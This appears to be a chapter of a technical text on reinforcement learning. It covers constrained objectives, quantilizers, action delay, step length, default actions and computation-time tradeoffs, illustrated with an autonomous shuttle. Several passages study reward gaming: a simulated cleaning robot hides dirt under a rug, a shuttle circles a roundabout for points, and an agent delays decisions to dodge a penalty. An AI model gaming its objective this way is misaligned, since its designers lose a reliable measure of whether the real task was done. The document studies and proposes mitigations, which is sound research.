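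The Bolt study trains the robot by treating a violation as a possible end to the run. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same method and explains that a violation cancels all future reward with some probability, so the designers don't have to tune penalties. The agent still loses reward for a violation, but the amount now depends on how much reward lies ahead. A shuttle would lose far more by breaking a rule at the start of its route than just before the terminus.

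*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the results of only the worst runs. In the example of ten events on one trip in ten, the average is 1 but the CVaR of the worst 10% of trips is 10, so a CVaR limit of 3 would rule out this behavior. CVaR limits are difficult to train with because the agent has to learn from rare events. If it trains on 1,000 trips and the limit covers the worst 1%, it has only ten trips from which to learn whether it is meeting the limit.

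A limit can also apply to every run or every step. Sauté gives each run a cost budget and shows the agent how much is left, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. In the car test, at most 1% of its runs had any cost, but those runs must have averaged at least 22, since the overall average was 0.2. Tomilin and colleagues found it safe on only 6 of their 24 tasks, and its behaviour was otherwise close to that of an agent with no limit. The phrase "almost surely safe" in the method's full title describes the policy it is meant to learn, and a trained agent can fall well short of that.

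Enforcing a limit in every state requires a separate weight for each state, since a metre of clearance matters more beside a school than on an empty road. There are too many states to list, so a neural network has to estimate the weights. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the standard way of updating these weights then makes training oscillate severely, and proposes an extra penalty to stabilize it.

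More fundamentally, an absolute limit may be impossible to meet. If a child steps out 5 m ahead of a shuttle that needs 12.5 m to stop, no policy can prevent the collision, and the only way to guarantee zero collisions is to keep the shuttle in the depot. Designers can instead limit things the shuttle controls, such as its speed past parked vans, and a separate component can enforce those limits while the system runs.

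A *strict priority ordering* compares policies on the most important outcome first and uses the next only to break ties. The shuttle would minimise collisions, then discomfort, then journey time. However, exact ties are rare when outcomes vary continuously. Driving always carries slightly more risk than parking, so the shuttle would again never leave the depot. The usual fix is to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, which turns the top priority into an ordinary limit. CRPO does something similar during training, reducing the limited quantity whenever it is above the limit and otherwise improving the reward.

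### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Limits can also target known ways of gaming a reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test with a deliberate gap between the written objective and the intended one. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean four patches of dirt from a 5 × 5 grid. It earns reward for every square that does not look dirty to a sensor. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, as the designer intends, or cover it with a rug, and the square registers as clean either way.

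A robot trained on the sensor's score covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then added a penalty of 1 for each patch the robot covered and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, and its final sensor score was the same as before.

These costs account for the whole gap between the two objectives. Each patch that stops looking dirty has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's grip, so

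gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

If the program kept the robot's cost from ever exceeding K, the number of patches delivered on every run would be at least the gain in sensor score minus K. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average cost, but it only sets a minimum relative to the sensor score, so a robot that did nothing would also satisfy it.

Osei tested a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, like the penalties at the start of this section, rather than that hard limit. The retrained robot also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Osei reports that the final policy never abandoned dirt, but its remaining cost of 1 can only have come from a patch it picked up and failed to deliver. The original robot's figures are also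 slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives the two robots' gains as 2 and 3 even though both started from the same grid and finished with the same sensor score.

The test used only one grid layout, and Osei wrote the costs with both tricks already in mind. A designer who knows that the shuttle can collect points by circling a roundabout can forbid it in the same way, but a trick that nobody has thought of is harder to prevent.

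### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Some proposals aim to guard against unknown errors in the reward by making the agent pursue it less hard. The simplest is to cap the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a cap can remove the incentive for unlikely strategies with enormous payoffs, but it does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The cap may need to apply to the total rather than to each step. If the shuttle's total is capped at 5,000 points, it gains nothing from a 126th lap of the roundabout, but the first 125 laps together still earn as much as a completed trip.

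*Satisficing* means accepting any option whose expected score passes a threshold, rather than looking for the best one. A satisficing shuttle with a threshold of 4,900 points might complete the route or circle the roundabout, and the rule does not favour the route. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes another objection, that a powerful satisficer might build a second system that maximises the score, because that is an effective way to pass the threshold. This objection matters little for a shuttle that can only steer, accelerate and brake.

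Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted set of actions. For example, the designers might record 1,000 trips by human drivers, rank them by the written reward and have the agent imitate a random one of the top 100, so that q = 0.1. If the trip that scored highest did so because of a dangerous manoeuvre that the reward didn't penalise, a maximiser would copy that trip every time, while the quantilizer would copy it one time in 100.

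If the drivers take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the drivers' expected harm, even when the reward doesn't include that harm. With q = 0.1, the bound is ten times the drivers' expected harm, which can still be too much. If human drivers crash once per million kilometres, the quantilizer could crash as often as once per 100,000 kilometres. The quantilizer can also reach the bound. If drivers run a red light on one trip in ten and those trips are the fastest, the quantilizer runs a red light on every trip.

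The bound gets much worse if the agent quantilizes each decision separately, because the factor of ten grows to 100 after two decisions and 1,000 after three, and the shuttle makes 5,000 decisions per trip. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) avoids this by ranking whole runs and training a neural network to imitate the best ones. On three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward, it compares this method with full optimisation and with imitating all the runs. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over.

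Quantilizers outperformed full optimisation on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, so much of the benefit seems to have come from copying people. Carey also showed that the quantilizers' guarantee holds when the reward overvalues behaviour, but if the reward mainly undervalues good behaviour, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

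Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly restricts all of an agent's planning, including useful planning, and that the benefits are unlikely to justify this loss. The objection is weaker for a shuttle, because passengers need a competent driver rather than the best possible one, and human drivers can supply plenty of examples of competent driving.

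Finally, designers can subtract points for *side effects*, which are changes to the world that the task did not require. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that to do this well, an agent has to know the value of everything around it, including things its reward ignores. A simple measure of change would penalise the shuttle for moving passengers 5 km, which is its job, but barely penalise it for frightening a cyclist off the road. If the measure compares each action with standing still, it also treats standing still as harmless, even when the shuttle is blocking an ambulance.

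## How delay and step length change what the agent does

In a real-time environment, the state always changes at least slightly between when the agent chooses an action and when the action takes effect, but designers usually write reward functions and limits as if it didn't. At 10 m/s, the shuttle moves 1 m during a delay of 100 ms and 5 m during a delay of 500 ms. The length of the time step matters too, because discount factors and per-step rewards apply once per step, however long the step is. Designers who make the shuttle decide more often can therefore change its objective without changing the formula.

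### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Five things have to happen before the shuttle slows down. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Usual time | Slow case | Why it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera takes and sends an image | 30 ms | 40 ms | Dim light needs a longer exposure |
| Software finds people and vehicles in it | 80 ms | 250 ms | A crowded street contains more objects |
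| Software chooses an action | 40 ms | 120 ms | More road users mean more possibilities to check |
| The command travels to the brakes | 10 ms | 40 ms | Other messages use the same wires |
| The brakes build up force | 40 ms | 50 ms | Wear and temperature |
| **Total** | **200 ms** | **500 ms** | |

The shuttle travels 2 m before it starts to brake in the usual case and 5 m in the slow one. The stages also tend to be slow at the same time, since a crowded street slows both the second and the third. Designers who treat the stages as independent will underestimate how often the total delay is long.

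Waiting for the next image or time step adds to the delay. If the camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian moves just after one of them, the movement goes unseen for almost 100 ms. A command that is ready just after a time step begins may have to wait for the next one. Researchers therefore usually round the total delay up to whole steps, so 210 ms counts as three steps of 100 ms.

Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, divide the total delay into the time to observe, the time to compute and the time to apply the action. An agent can measure the first two, but when it chooses an action it cannot know how long the command will take to arrive. To see how much such delays vary, they sent 100,000 messages over the WiFi in a university library at lunchtime to a server that replied at once. They measured the round trip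 in steps of 8 ms. The median was one step, but 1% of trips took 16 steps or more, and the longest took 49, or 392 ms. A shuttle steered over this network would usually travel less than 10 cm while waiting for a reply, but occasionally almost 4 m. The long delays came in bursts, so the shuttle would receive several late commands in a row.

### Acting on an old picture

A policy trained in a simulator that waits for each action learns which action suits the state it observes. On the road, the policy chooses an action for where the shuttle was a moment ago. Suppose the delay is 300 ms and the shuttle drifts left. The policy steers right, but the next two images still show the drift because the correction has not taken effect, so the policy steers further right each time. When the corrections take effect, they are too large and the shuttle swings across the lane. Each choice would have been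 right in the simulator, where every correction showed up in the next image.

The agent can avoid some of this by keeping track of the commands it has already sent. Simon Ramstedt and Christopher Pal built this into their model of real-time decisions in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has exactly one time step to choose an action. While the world responds to the present action aₜ, the agent works out the next one:

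- the next state sₜ₊₁ depends on sₜ and aₜ
- the next action aₜ₊₁ also depends on sₜ and aₜ

The pending action therefore becomes part of the state, and the policy receives the pair (sₜ, aₜ) rather than sₜ alone. Ramstedt and Pal proved that this model is equivalent to ordinary turn-based interaction with a one-step delay, so existing theory still applies. With a delay of d steps, the state has to include all d actions that the agent has chosen but that have not yet taken effect.

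Suppose two shuttles are travelling at 10 m/s, receive the same image and have a delay of five steps. The first has five pending commands to hold its speed, and the second has five to brake fully. When those commands have run, half a second later, the first will still be moving at 10 m/s and the second at 8 m/s. The shuttles therefore need different commands now, even though their images are the same.

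Showing the agent the action in flight is not always enough. Ramstedt and Pal ran a standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), on ordinary and real-time versions of several simulated robot tasks. Even with this information, SAC did worse in the real-time versions. They think this is because it had to learn from experience that a newly chosen action does nothing for one step. Their own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic (RTAC), has that fact built in. It learned faster than SAC in real time, and on four of six tasks it also beat SAC on the ordinary versions, where the simulation waits for the agent to choose each action.

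RTAC also did better in a driving simulator, where the car had to stay on the road and steer around pedestrians. However, these results cover a delay of only one step, and Ramstedt and Pal suspect that some of RTAC's advantage comes from a network design that has little to do with delay.

### Delay costs more in an unpredictable world

Wikman and colleagues use a coin to illustrate the limits of any remedy for delay. An agent earns a point each time it names the face that the coin is showing. Without delay it is always right, but with a delay of one step it has to name the result of the next toss, so it is right half the time and training cannot improve that. In a perfectly predictable world, delay would in principle do no harm, because the agent could calculate the state in which its action would take effect.

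In practice, learning programs perform worse with longer delays even in a predictable environment. Wikman and colleagues trained an existing algorithm for delayed tasks on a simulated running robot. When the robot's movements were perfectly predictable, increasing the delay from three steps to 18 lowered its score by 30%, from 8,159 to 5,730. When they added strong random noise to its actions, the same increase lowered its score by 59%, from 4,929 to 2,042.

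Matthew Riemer and colleagues give a formula for this effect in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. In the worst case, the agent's loss from a delay of d steps grows in proportion to

1 − pᵈ

If p is 0.99, this is 5% for a delay of five steps and 18% for a delay of 20. A delay of half a second may do little harm on an empty road, where p is close to 1, but it matters a great deal outside a school at three o'clock, where p is much lower.

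### Predicting where the action will land

One remedy for delay is to predict the state when the action will take effect and choose an action for that state. *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) does this with a buffer of planned actions. While the computer works on a new plan, the robot carries out actions from the old one. The program uses those actions to predict the robot's state when the new plan begins, and plans from there.

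Each plan has to contain enough actions to last until the next one is ready. If planning takes time T and each step lasts Δt, the minimum is

number of actions = ⌊T/Δt⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A shuttle that needs 250 ms to plan and acts every 100 ms needs at least three actions per plan. Longer plans give the computer more time but rely more heavily on the prediction, whose errors accumulate. El Asri and colleagues therefore start from the known physics of the machine and use learning to refine it. They report that their method outperformed the alternatives on a real motorised pendulum that has to swing itself upright and balance.

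A pendulum is an easy test because its motion follows from its physics. The shuttle could predict its own position half a second ahead to within a few centimetres, but predicting whether a child at the kerb will run is much more like predicting the coin.

### When the delay keeps changing

Many methods require the delay to be constant. If it varies, engineers can hold every action back until the longest expected delay has passed. Every action then takes effect after the same known delay, but that delay is the longest one expected. On the library's WiFi, this would mean waiting 16 steps for replies that usually arrive in one.

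Wikman and colleagues instead have the agent send a table of actions, with each row for a different delay. For the shuttle, the first row might specify gentle braking if the message arrives within one step, and the third row harder braking if it takes three, because the shuttle will by then be closer to the obstacle. A small program next to the brakes measures the actual delay and picks the matching row. The rest of that row lists the actions for later steps if no newer message arrives.

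This method, called ACDA, was tested on five simulated robots with the delays recorded in the library. The middle column gives the best score among three methods that hold back every action for 16 steps.

| Simulated robot | SAC, no allowance for delay | Best with a fixed delay | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 1,008 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
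| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
| Walker2d | 514 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

The comparison puts the fixed-delay methods at a disadvantage, because they can do better if they assume a shorter delay and accept that some messages will arrive later than that. When the researchers tried several assumed delays for each rival and used its best result, ACDA still came first in 15 of 25 tests. To estimate which of its earlier commands will have arrived, ACDA assumes that they took as long as the present one, so it relies on delays that stay similar from one moment to the next.

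### Several computations at once

Suppose the shuttle uses a large model that takes 500 ms to choose an action. If it finishes one decision before it starts the next, it produces two actions a second, and something else has to supply the actions for the other eight steps in that second. Riemer and colleagues call the resulting loss *inaction* and show that it can persist no matter how long the agent learns.

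One solution is to run several copies of the model with staggered starts. Five copies that start 100 ms apart supply one action for every step. In Tetris, models with a million parameters or more did no better than random play when they made one decision at a time. Staggered copies scored much higher, even when the model had a billion parameters.

Staggering lets the shuttle make more decisions, but each action is still based on an image taken 500 ms and 5 m earlier. In the Atari experiments, staggered agents beat human players at Krull, a predictable game, despite long delays, but had great difficulty staying at a human level in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably. The method also needs more hardware as the model gets slower. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own processor, and El Asri and colleagues object that a robot's onboard computer rarely has that much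 spare hardware.

*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network whose layers work on different images at the same time. Each layer processes the output of the one before. Usually the first layer waits for the last to finish before starting on a new image, but in this design it starts as soon as it has finished with the previous image. A network with five layers that take 100 ms each can then produce an action every 100 ms, although each image still takes 500 ms to pass through all five.

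*Skip connections* shorten this delay by carrying the newest image past most of the layers. The final action then combines a quick reaction to that image with a more careful analysis of older ones. One trained agent still earned some reward after its slow path was cut, but it performed poorly without its fast paths.

On four simulated robots, agents with skip connections averaged 79% of the score of an agent with no delay. They reached 96% on two simple maze tasks and 52% on six small arcade games. Further training is unlikely to close the gap. When trained to imitate an undelayed expert that scored about 11,000 on the running robot, the design reached only 7,590, roughly what it had achieved by learning on its own. The short path seems too simple to express the expert's behaviour.

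The paper reports that parallel layers speed up computation by 6% to 350%, but the highest figure comes from a 100-layer network on a graphics processor. The agents in the experiments had at most five layers.

### Large robot models and chunks of actions

The delay is greatest for *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. They are usually too slow to run at every step, so they produce a *chunk*, a sequence of actions for the next second or so. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that chunks make movement more consistent, but the robot reacts less to what happens while it carries one out.

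Suppose a chunk for the shuttle holds ten actions, or one second of driving, and takes 300 ms to compute. In *synchronous* execution, the robot finishes one chunk before the model starts on the next. *FutureRTC* (2026) notes that the robot then stalls between chunks. A robot arm can pause over a table, but the shuttle would travel 3 m without instructions while the model computes the next chunk.

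In *asynchronous* execution, the model starts on the next chunk while three actions remain in the current one. The shuttle never runs out of instructions, but each chunk starts from an image that is already 300 ms old. The last of its ten actions begins 1.2 seconds after the image, by which time the shuttle may have travelled 12 m, almost its whole braking distance. The true figure would be higher, because this calculation leaves out the time it takes to obtain the image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also leaves this time out of its definition of delay.

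Consecutive chunks can also conflict where they meet. Suppose one chunk steers left around a fallen branch and the next, based on a newer image, steers right. Either plan would work, but a shuttle that switches halfway hits the branch. A widely used method called *real-time chunking* prevents these sudden switches. As *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) explains, the method fixes the actions from the old chunk that will certainly run and has the model fill in the rest to match, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The original version requires no change to training. A later version trains the model with simulated delays by giving it the first few actions of a sequence and having it complete the rest.

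This makes the movement smooth but gives the model no newer information. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adds a small, fast network that receives the latest image. The large model proposes several chunks in the background. When the robot needs one, the small network adjusts each proposal, and a third network, trained to predict success, picks the best.

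This method was tested on a robot that had to pass objects, balance a ball, kick in table football and pick up moving items. With at most ten minutes of practice data from the robot, average success rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30 attempts. The 12.5 was measured before any practice, so the gain reflects both practice and quicker reactions. The small network can change each action only within a set range. This keeps it close to the large model's sensible behaviour, but a small range might not let it turn gentle acceleration into an emergency stop.

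The table compares these designs for a shuttle whose model takes 500 ms to run. It shows the age of the newest image used to choose an action, excluding delays in the camera and brakes.

| Design | When a decision first takes effect | At the last step it controls |
|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time, held until the next | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Five staggered copies | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Five parallel layers with skip connections | 0.1 s by the short path | 0.1 s by the short path |
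| Chunks of ten actions | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Chunks of ten, adjusted at the start | Close to 0 s | 0.9 s |

Dong and colleagues adjust a chunk of actions just before it runs, so the later actions still rely on an increasingly old image. Shorter chunks would help, as long as the large model can produce them in time.

### The clock is part of the objective

Delay changes which state an action lands in. The length of the time step changes how much the agent cares about what follows. The weights that a discount factor γ gives to successive rewards add up to

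1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 the total is 100, so the agent plans roughly as if it cared about the next 100 steps and nothing later. In seconds, this planning horizon is

horizon ≈ Δt/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the horizon is 10 seconds at ten decisions a second, but only one second at 100 decisions a second. Outcomes beyond the horizon still count, but with much less weight. A crash three seconds ahead is 30 steps away at the slower rate and keeps about 74% of its weight (0.99³⁰), while at the faster rate it is 300 steps away and keeps about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

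To keep the same attitude to the future, the designers have to convert the discount factor:

new γ = old γ^(new Δt/old Δt)

For the shuttle, this is 0.99^(0.01/0.1), or about 0.999. Any shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) needs the new value as well.

When the step length changes, the rewards need a separate check. A one-off event such as a crash should keep its score. A reward that the agent collects at every step should shrink in proportion to the step, because otherwise an agent that takes ten times as many steps in the same period will collect ten times as much. A reward of one point per metre needs no conversion, because the shuttle covers less ground in a shorter step.

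Suppose the shuttle earns 1 point for every step at full speed, loses 200 for a crash and scores 0 for staying parked. The table gives the discounted score for driving at full speed for three seconds and then crashing.

| Decisions per second | γ | Points per step | From driving | From the crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 | 26 | −148 | −122 |
| 100, nothing converted | 0.99 | 1 | 95 | −10 | +85 |
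| 100, only γ converted | 0.999 | 1 | 259 | −148 | +111 |
| 100, only the reward converted | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.5 | −9.8 | −0.3 |
| 100, both converted | 0.999 | 0.1 | 26 | −148 | −122 |

In the second and third rows, the shuttle scores higher for driving into a crash than for staying parked. The penalty is the same, and a reviewer who read only the reward function would see no change. Converting only γ makes the total worse than converting nothing, because the agent now values the distant future properly but collects far too much reward before then.

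Limits can change in the same way. The previous section's limit of 0.1% of steps let the shuttle break a rule five times per trip. At a hundred decisions a second, the same limit allows 50 violations. The total time in violation is the same, but it could now be split into 50 separate incidents.

The problem also arises when the computer's speed sets the step length. If the agent applies γ = 0.99 once per decision and each decision takes 500 ms, its horizon is 50 seconds. An upgrade that cuts the decision time to 100 ms also cuts the horizon to 10 seconds. Designers can avoid this by discounting by elapsed time rather than by the number of decisions.

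### Why very short steps make learning harder

Short steps let the agent react sooner, but they may have drawbacks even after the designers have converted γ and the rewards. Ramstedt and Pal warn that shorter steps can make current algorithms perform worse. According to Riemer and colleagues, earlier experiments on robots found that short steps make it harder to work out which action caused a result, while long ones make it harder to learn quick reactions.

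For the shuttle, full braking for one 100 ms step lowers the speed by 0.4 m/s. With 10 ms steps, the change is 0.04 m/s, and the agent makes 50,000 decisions per trip instead of 5,000. Each decision has about a tenth of the effect, so the difference in return between a good action and a bad one is also about a tenth as large. The traffic is just as unpredictable as before, which makes that smaller difference much harder for the agent to detect. After a crash, the agent also has to trace the outcome back through 300 decisions instead of 30 to reach the one that mattered three seconds earlier.

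Short steps also weaken exploration, because an agent learns partly by trying random actions. If the shuttle chooses at random between full braking and equally strong acceleration at every step, its speed typically changes by about 1.3 m/s over one second with 100 ms steps, but by only about 0.4 m/s with 10 ms steps. Random choices that last only 10 ms mostly cancel out, so the agent stays close to its present behaviour and rarely finds out what stopping would achieve.

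The best step length therefore depends on the task and the computer. Ramstedt and Pal suggest matching the step to the time the policy takes to choose an action, so the agent starts on a new observation as soon as it finishes the last. If the policy takes 30 ms and the step lasts 100 ms, each finished action waits 70 ms for no benefit. In one test by Anokin and colleagues, halving the time between observations brought the running robot to 87% of the undelayed agent's score.

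### The default action is part of the specification

Whatever the design, some decisions arrive late, and a default action is taken instead. Riemer and colleagues include this default in the definition of the task as a default policy, β, alongside the states, actions and rewards. The agent cannot change β, so learning cannot improve a poor default.

Suppose the shuttle is moving at 8 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² and steering around a parked van when its computer stops sending commands for one second.

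| Default | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | 8.5 m | 9 m/s | It keeps turning after it has passed the van |
| Hold speed and straighten the wheels | 8 m | 8 m/s | It may head for the van or the opposite lane |
| Brake gently (1 m/s²) along the planned path | 7.5 m | 7 m/s | It may not slow down enough |
| Brake fully (4 m/s²) along the planned path | 6 m | 4 m/s | Standing passengers fall, and a car behind may hit it |

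Repeating the last command is common because it is easy to build. Anokin and colleagues use it when their network is slower than the environment. El Asri and colleagues warn that it can perform badly when conditions change quickly. In Wikman and colleagues' system, the program next to the robot first carries out the later actions in the agent's table, which at least form part of a plan. If no message arrives before the table runs out, the program repeats the final action indefinitely, so for a shuttle that action should bring it to a stop.

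A slow agent can spend most of its time under the default, β. If the shuttle's model takes 500 ms and makes one decision at a time, the default covers four of every five steps, or 4,000 of the 5,000 in a trip. β is then at least as much the driving policy as the model is.

The default also affects what the agent learns to do when it is on time. An agent that trains with repeated commands should learn to prefer commands that are safe to hold for a while, such as a slight turn rather than a sharp one. If the operator later switches the default to full braking, the agent keeps these cautious habits even though it no longer needs them. An agent that learned to rely on automatic braking may issue sharp commands, which become dangerous if the operator switches the default to repeating the last command.

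The reward function also has to cover the default action. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard by default when the agent decides too late, and the reward function penalizes the agent's hard-braking commands but not the default braking. An agent that can influence how long it computes may then learn to decide late whenever a hard stop is useful, to avoid the penalty. The designers can prevent this by scoring what the vehicle does rather than what the agent commands.

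Doing nothing is also a choice, and how much it hurts the agent depends on the task. Riemer and colleagues used "press no button" as the default in both of their Game Boy games. In Pokémon, the game mostly stays still until the player acts, so a slow agent loses little but time, whereas in Tetris the pieces keep falling while the agent does nothing.

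## Choosing how long to compute before acting

More computing usually improves a decision but also delays it. Suppose a parked van blocks the shuttle's lane. After 100 ms of computing, the shuttle has a safe but jerky plan, and after 400 ms it has a smooth one. By then it is 3 m closer to the van, and the smooth path may no longer exist. If the van were 100 m ahead on an otherwise empty road, the extra 300 ms would make almost no difference. The best computing time varies from one decision to the next, and either the designers choose it in advance or the agent chooses it while driving.

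### Algorithms that can stop at any time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. A program that always takes two seconds fails when it has less time and does no better when it has more. Dean and Boddy proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and still return an answer. The answers improve predictably with time, and the computer can pause one computation to work on another with little overhead.

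A *performance profile* shows how good an answer is after a given amount of computing. Often the first moments of computing improve the answer most, and later ones add less and less. A robot with several objects to classify should therefore spend each moment on the object whose answer will improve most. Similarly, a shuttle that already has a fairly good plan for passing a van should switch to planning for a cyclist it has only just detected.

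For most of their analysis, Dean and Boddy assumed that more computing never makes an answer worse. They acknowledged that it can, because the observations behind the answer go out of date.

### The value of computation

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision minus the loss caused by the delay. The table gives invented scores for the shuttle's plan to pass the van. Each 100 ms of computing lowers the score by 10 points on a quiet road and by 30 points outside a school.

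| Computing time | Quality of the plan | Net score, quiet road | Net score, outside a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 200 ms | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 300 ms | 88 | 58 | −2 |
| 400 ms | 92 | 52 | −28 |

On the quiet road, the second 100 ms gains 20 points and loses 10 to the delay, so it is worthwhile. The third gains only 8, so the shuttle should stop at 200 ms. Outside the school it should stop at 100 ms. This rule works if the gains shrink steadily. If a search turns up little for 300 ms and then a much better route, the agent has to look further ahead than the next 100 ms to know that continuing is worthwhile.

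Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1, and each second of delay costs c. Then

net value = 1 − e^(−kt) − ct

The agent should stop when another instant of computing adds exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

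t = ln(k/c)/k

In the example, k is 0.1 and the delay penalty c is 0.04, so the agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, which gives a net value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best computing time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, the agent should act at once.

Designers can also get the weight on delay wrong. If they set it to 0.04 per second when the correct value is 0.08, the agent still computes for 9.16 seconds. The answer is worth 0.60 but the delay loses 0.73, so the agent would have done better not to compute at all.

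### The best program for the machine

Deciding how long to compute also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Researchers call this the regress problem. Dean and Boddy treat the time spent deciding as negligible when the robot has few events to handle. Horvitz and Breese add a small constant for it, 0.01 seconds in the example above.

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that finding the ideal amount of computation for a decision is often harder than making the decision. They suggest comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected score when machine M runs program l in environments E. A program has *bounded optimality* if it has the highest V of any program M can run.

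This standard counts the time a program takes. A chess program that picks the perfect move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long scores badly because it loses on time. The best program may well use a crude rule to decide when to stop computing, as long as no other program on the same machine does better. The best program may be different on a faster computer, even with the same objective.

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for some simple cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must deal with each letter before the next arrives. The machine has several procedures, each with a running time t and an expected quality q. If the deadline is known, it should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, it should run the procedure with the highest q − ct.

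An unknown deadline is harder. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine has these three procedures:

| Procedure | Quality | Chance of finishing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The 7-second procedure gives the best answers but too rarely finishes in time. Running the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one also scores 0.25. The quick answer protects against an early deadline but delays the better answer by two seconds, and here the two effects cancel out.

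Nobody can search through every possible program for a real agent. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Bounded optimality is therefore more useful as a standard for comparing designs than as a method for finding them.

### A small network that decides when to think

One practical design combines a fast policy, a slow planner and a small neural network, called a *gate*, that decides how long the planner should run. Muppidi and colleagues tested this design in games. Their planner uses *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the game to find a good move. In games where the world keeps moving, the agent works as follows:

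1. The gate looks at the current state and picks a search time of one to four frames.
2. The search starts in the background and runs 32 simulations per frame.
3. While it runs, a fast *reflex policy* chooses a move for every frame, using the latest state. A four-frame search needs three reflex moves.
4. On the last frame, the agent plays the move that the search chose, and the gate decides again.

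The reflex policy is the planner's own neural network without the search. Running it takes about 2 ms, while a frame lasts about 111 ms. The search simulates the same reflex moves the agent will make, so it plans for the state in which its answer will take effect. The gate needs only one pass through a small network, which takes far less time than a search. This avoids the regress in practice, because the agent learns during training when to think.

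The researchers trained the planner first, then the gate on top of it, without changing the planner. They did not penalize the gate for search time. Anything that goes wrong in the game during a long search already lowers the agent's return, so nobody has to guess a value for c. They did have to discount by frames rather than by decisions, as the previous section recommends.

They also tested the design on fast versions of the board games Hex and Go, in which the position doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has limited time. When a player's time ran out, the reflex policy took over. The table compares the gate with the best fixed search time in each game. For Hex and Go, the score is the average match result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0.

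| Game | Best fixed search time | Its score | Gate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, the search ran 32 simulations per frame whatever search time the gate selected, so the gain came from better timing rather than more computing. Picking the search time at random did worse than using any fixed time.

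In Tetris, the best fixed search time was three frames, but the gate never chose three. It reacted at once when the board was nearly empty and mostly searched for two or four frames when the board was crowded. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was near and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. In Snake, it searched longer when the snake had little room to move. The best response to danger therefore depends on whether there is time to think, so "think longer when in danger" would be a poor general rule.

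The penalty for running out of time also changes what the agent has to be good at. In a version of Speed Hex where a player who ran out of time lost immediately, the gate scored 0.89 against an opponent that always ran 128 simulations. Muppidi and colleagues say the gate could win largely by managing its clock cautiously rather than by playing better Hex.

### From simulated time to real time

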